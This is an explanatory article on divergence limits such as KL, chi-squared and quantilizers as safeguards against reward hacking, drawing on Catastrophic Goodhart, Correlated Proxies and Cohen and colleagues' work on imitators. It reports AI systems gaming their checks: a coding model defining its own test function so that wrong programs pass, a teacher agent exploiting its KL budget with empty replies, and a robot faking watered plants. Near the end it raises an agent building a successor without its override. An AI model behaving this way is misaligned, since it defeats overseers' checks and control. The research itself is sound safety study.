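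| Action | Points | Driver | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order (quantilizer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 1 | 50% | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake on the left | 2 | 30% | 19.8% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Overtake on the right | 3 | 15% | 21.1% | 54.0% | 75% |
| Brake late and overtake | 4 | 4.9% | 14.8% | 33.7% | 24.5% |
| Cut across the grass | 10 | 0.1% | 28.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Average points | | 1.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
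| Average real value | | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For KL, the limit corresponds to γ = 1.315. Staying behind then has a weight of 0.5 × e^(1/1.315), or 1.07, and cutting across the grass has a weight of 0.001 × e^(10/1.315), or 2.01. The KL-limited system exploits the fault by cutting across the grass 28.9% of the time, 289 times as often as the driver, and its real value is hardly better than the driver's. The quantilizer cuts across 0.5% of the time, five times as often as the driver. Both policies have a KL divergence of log 5 from the driver, the quantilizer because it takes each of its actions five times as often as the driver does.

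At infinite order, a fixed limit on the distance is much safer than a penalty. With a penalty, the best policy in this example copies the driver exactly if γ is above about 1.19, and always cuts across the grass if γ is lower. The penalty γ log c rises more slowly as c grows, so if exploiting the fault at all is better than copying the driver, exploiting it every time is best.

Taylor raised an objection to her own proposal. If a person and a machine can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the machine can't solve them the way the person does, its imitation of the person will rarely produce a correct grid. The imitator described earlier gets about one grid in 194 right, so a quantilizer with a maximum ratio of 5 would solve only 2.6% of puzzles. A ratio of 194 would let the quantilizer solve them all, but would also let it always do anything else that the imitator does once in 194 attempts.

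A KL limit of log 5 would allow the machine to solve about 43% of the puzzles. But limits of finite order let the machine use some methods far more often than the imitation would, so they give little assurance that it solves puzzles in a humanlike way. Taylor suggested that something like Christiano's meeting-halfway procedure might be necessary.

### Rare but very large errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL limit can protect against a faulty reward. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the real value of an output and X is the error. Whether the limit can protect against this error depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0.

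"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the base model's measured reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base model, some policy's average measured reward exceeds the target while its divergence stays below the limit. The policy occasionally produces an output whose measured reward is far too high and otherwise copies the base model.

Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer by t points, and a policy writes such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. This adds about 10 points to the policy's average measured reward for any large t. The last two columns show the policy's KL divergence from the base model if the base model writes these answers with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

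| Overrating, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain at almost zero distance by exploiting larger errors less often. At t = 1,000,000, even a gain of 1,000 points requires a distance of only 0.034 nats. With the light tail, larger errors are so much rarer that the required distance stays near 10 nats.

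The policy's real value barely changes, because nearly all its answers are the base model's. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that if real value is light-tailed, it can't rise much above the base model's average when KL is close to zero. They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises real value without limit.

The same problem can occur without a KL limit, in a system that keeps only outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the error in the measured reward is independent of real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average real value returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer selects outputs in the same way, so under the same conditions, loosening its limit eventually stops helping too.

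These theorems show that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that their independence assumption probably fails in practice. A designer can also rule out unlimited gains by bounding the reward. But if real gains and losses can be extreme, as in stock trading, a bounded reward gives the system little incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

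The paper also looked for heavy tails in actual reward models. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly like a bell curve. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats to the distance and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

Zhang and colleagues later trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter target reward model with token sequences that didn't have to be meaningful. With a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail, and the target reward kept rising while the rating from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off. The target reward model was given only the answer, not the question, which may have made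 meaningless answers easier to reward.

They saw the same pattern when they made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. But they used the same penalty weight at every order, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stricter. A heavier KL penalty might have prevented some of the decline.

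### Chi-squared limits

The *chi-squared divergence* is χ² = Σ q(a)²/p(a) − 1, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). For the heavy-tailed policies in the table above, χ² is about 100t, so it rises from 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last while KL falls towards zero.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. This bound requires σ to be finite. If the base model wrote the overrated answers with probability t^(−1.5), σ would be infinite, and chi-squared would shrink towards zero as KL does.

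Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this inequality to bound real value. Suppose the measured and real rewards have a correlation r over the situation-action pairs that the base policy visits. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations, the measured reward equals r times the real reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error. A change of policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², so

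real gain ≥ [measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. A measured gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a real gain of at least 0.375. A measured gain of 0.6 guarantees only that real reward has not fallen. If r is 0.5, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a real gain of at least 0.07.

This divergence is between the policies' footprints, or how often each situation-action pair occurs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on action probabilities alone generally can't give such a guarantee. In their simulation of diabetes care, the measured reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

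A discriminator estimated the divergence between footprints, as in GAIL. The table shows the real reward in four simulations. Higher rewards are better.

| Limit | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
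| Chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL between footprints | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared between footprints | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

In the insulin task, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures instead of action distributions. In the tomato task, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant appear watered, and the large improvement required both occupancy measures and chi-squared divergence. On a language-model task, where comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing action distributions, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 with no limit. These results use the penalty weight that gave each method its highest real reward. A designer without access to the real reward couldn't identify that weight.

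In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also argue that KL is too weak. They replace it with a chi-squared penalty when training a language model on a fixed set of human preferences. The replacement changes one line of a common algorithm and comes with a guarantee against over-optimising the learned preferences.

None of these limits prevents a system from dropping something the expert does. In the five-action example, neither the quantilizer nor the order-2 policy ever stays behind, even though the driver does so half the time. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in language models. Heavier penalties greatly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL, which penalises omissions, fell much more slowly.

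### Limiting the policy or improving the reward

A limit tight enough to stop an exploit may also stop useful learning. On coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could define its own test function so that wrong programs passed. Without a penalty, it did this in up to 49.8% of its answers. A heavy KL penalty suppressed the cheating but left the model's accuracy within 3 points of its starting value. The paper's own penalty also suppressed the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

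*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a pessimistic reward model, which is trained to give low scores when uncertain. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty cut the trained model's win rate from 40.2% to 7.2%. With the pessimistic reward model, removing the penalty raised the win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%. KL reached 114 nats in that case, so a large distance from the base model is not harmful in itself.

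*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a KL limit reduces the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward. It notes that some recent large-scale training of language models, including training with rule-based rewards, uses no KL penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more favourable to limits. It proves that even a little information about the real reward can yield a proxy that improves on current performance, if a KL penalty constrains the optimiser enough.

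In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead filter the events the system learns from. When an event brings an unexpected reward, the system forecasts two policies, one trained with that event and one without. It discards the event if the policy trained with it scores lower under the system's current reward estimate. In four small grid tasks and three robot simulations, this did about as well as training on the real reward. The method needs initial data free of exploits, and most of the tests used the true environment to compare the two policies.

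### A limit measured from a copy of the expert

So far, p has been the trusted policy itself, but when that policy is a person's, the designer has only an imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that being close to the imitator doesn't guarantee being close to the person. Suppose a person never does something harmful, and the imitator does it 1% of the time. The forward KL between the person and the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A reward-seeking system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite reverse KL from the person.

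The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program predicts the person well. Another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to get the highest reward. The recordings can't be used to distinguish the two programs, because both fit them equally well.

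If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the second program gets 2^(−20) times the weight of the first, or about one millionth. Every program for predicting the person has a modified version like this, so the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million once the event happens. Even if the person would never make the switch, making it adds at most 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, to the system's distance from the imitator, however long the system pursues reward afterwards.

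More demonstrations help surprisingly little. They rule out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The system can wait for a situation in which the imitator has to be unsure, so the difficulty goes beyond behaviour missing from a finite sample.

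One can prove that under a limit on total variation, only the highest-reward actions gain probability, even when the designer measures the limit from a perfect imitation. Switching to total variation from another common distance therefore may not make the system safer.

The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. An agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when another model classified the student's replies as positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

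With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to send empty replies, and the student did the same. The agent used much of the budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral gave further empty replies a high probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't maintain it as reliably. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original model's teaching beat the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and the 20-nat agent's 88.7%.

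If an agent always behaved in a way that people do in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, its KL divergence from people would be above 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues guess, without having measured it, that real teachers stay silent like this less often than that, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. The looping students described earlier exploited the same weakness, since a repetitive pattern adds little to the divergence once it has begun.

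The experiment supports the claim that a system can redirect an imitator to simple, unhelpful behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. It doesn't show that an advanced system would find a dangerous strategy this way. The silence was annoying rather than catastrophic. The sample was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and three at 10 after the researchers discarded one that had learned poorly.

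The tests show why a per-token limit can mislead. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the limit on total KL, empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20, even though the average KL per token fell.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose limiting the distance from a more cautious imitator, which an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced. This imitator keeps a set of models that are still reasonably probable given the demonstrations, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

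Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to overtaking on the left, and the remaining probability to overtaking on the right. The lowest probability for each side is 0.4, so the imitator overtakes on each side 40% of the time and asks for help the other 20%. If any of the models assigns zero probability to cutting across the grass, the imitator never does it.

If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's reverse KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its reverse KL from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The designer can make the true model very likely to stay in the set by keeping even models with small weights, but this leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

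The probability of asking falls over time because the sum of its cubes is finite, but the total number of requests may keep growing. For example, a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t satisfies the condition and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. No practical version of this imitator exists yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility. The limit could also prevent a system from doing useful things that its demonstrators couldn't do.

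Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still have the agent ask for help but no longer limit its distance from the expert. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a very large loss, −L. When it expects too low a reward, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If L is 1,000 and the agent would otherwise expect the maximum reward, a 0.2% chance of a lasting loss is enough to trigger the handover. The agent becomes wary of new situations because they could be the start of such a loss.

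Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the reward-seeking part of the agent never causes an event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, while calling on mentors less and less often. Like the cautious imitator, the agent is impossible to compute exactly. It avoids beneficial events that no mentor has caused, and it might build a successor that lacks the override and that a mentor might be unable to stop.
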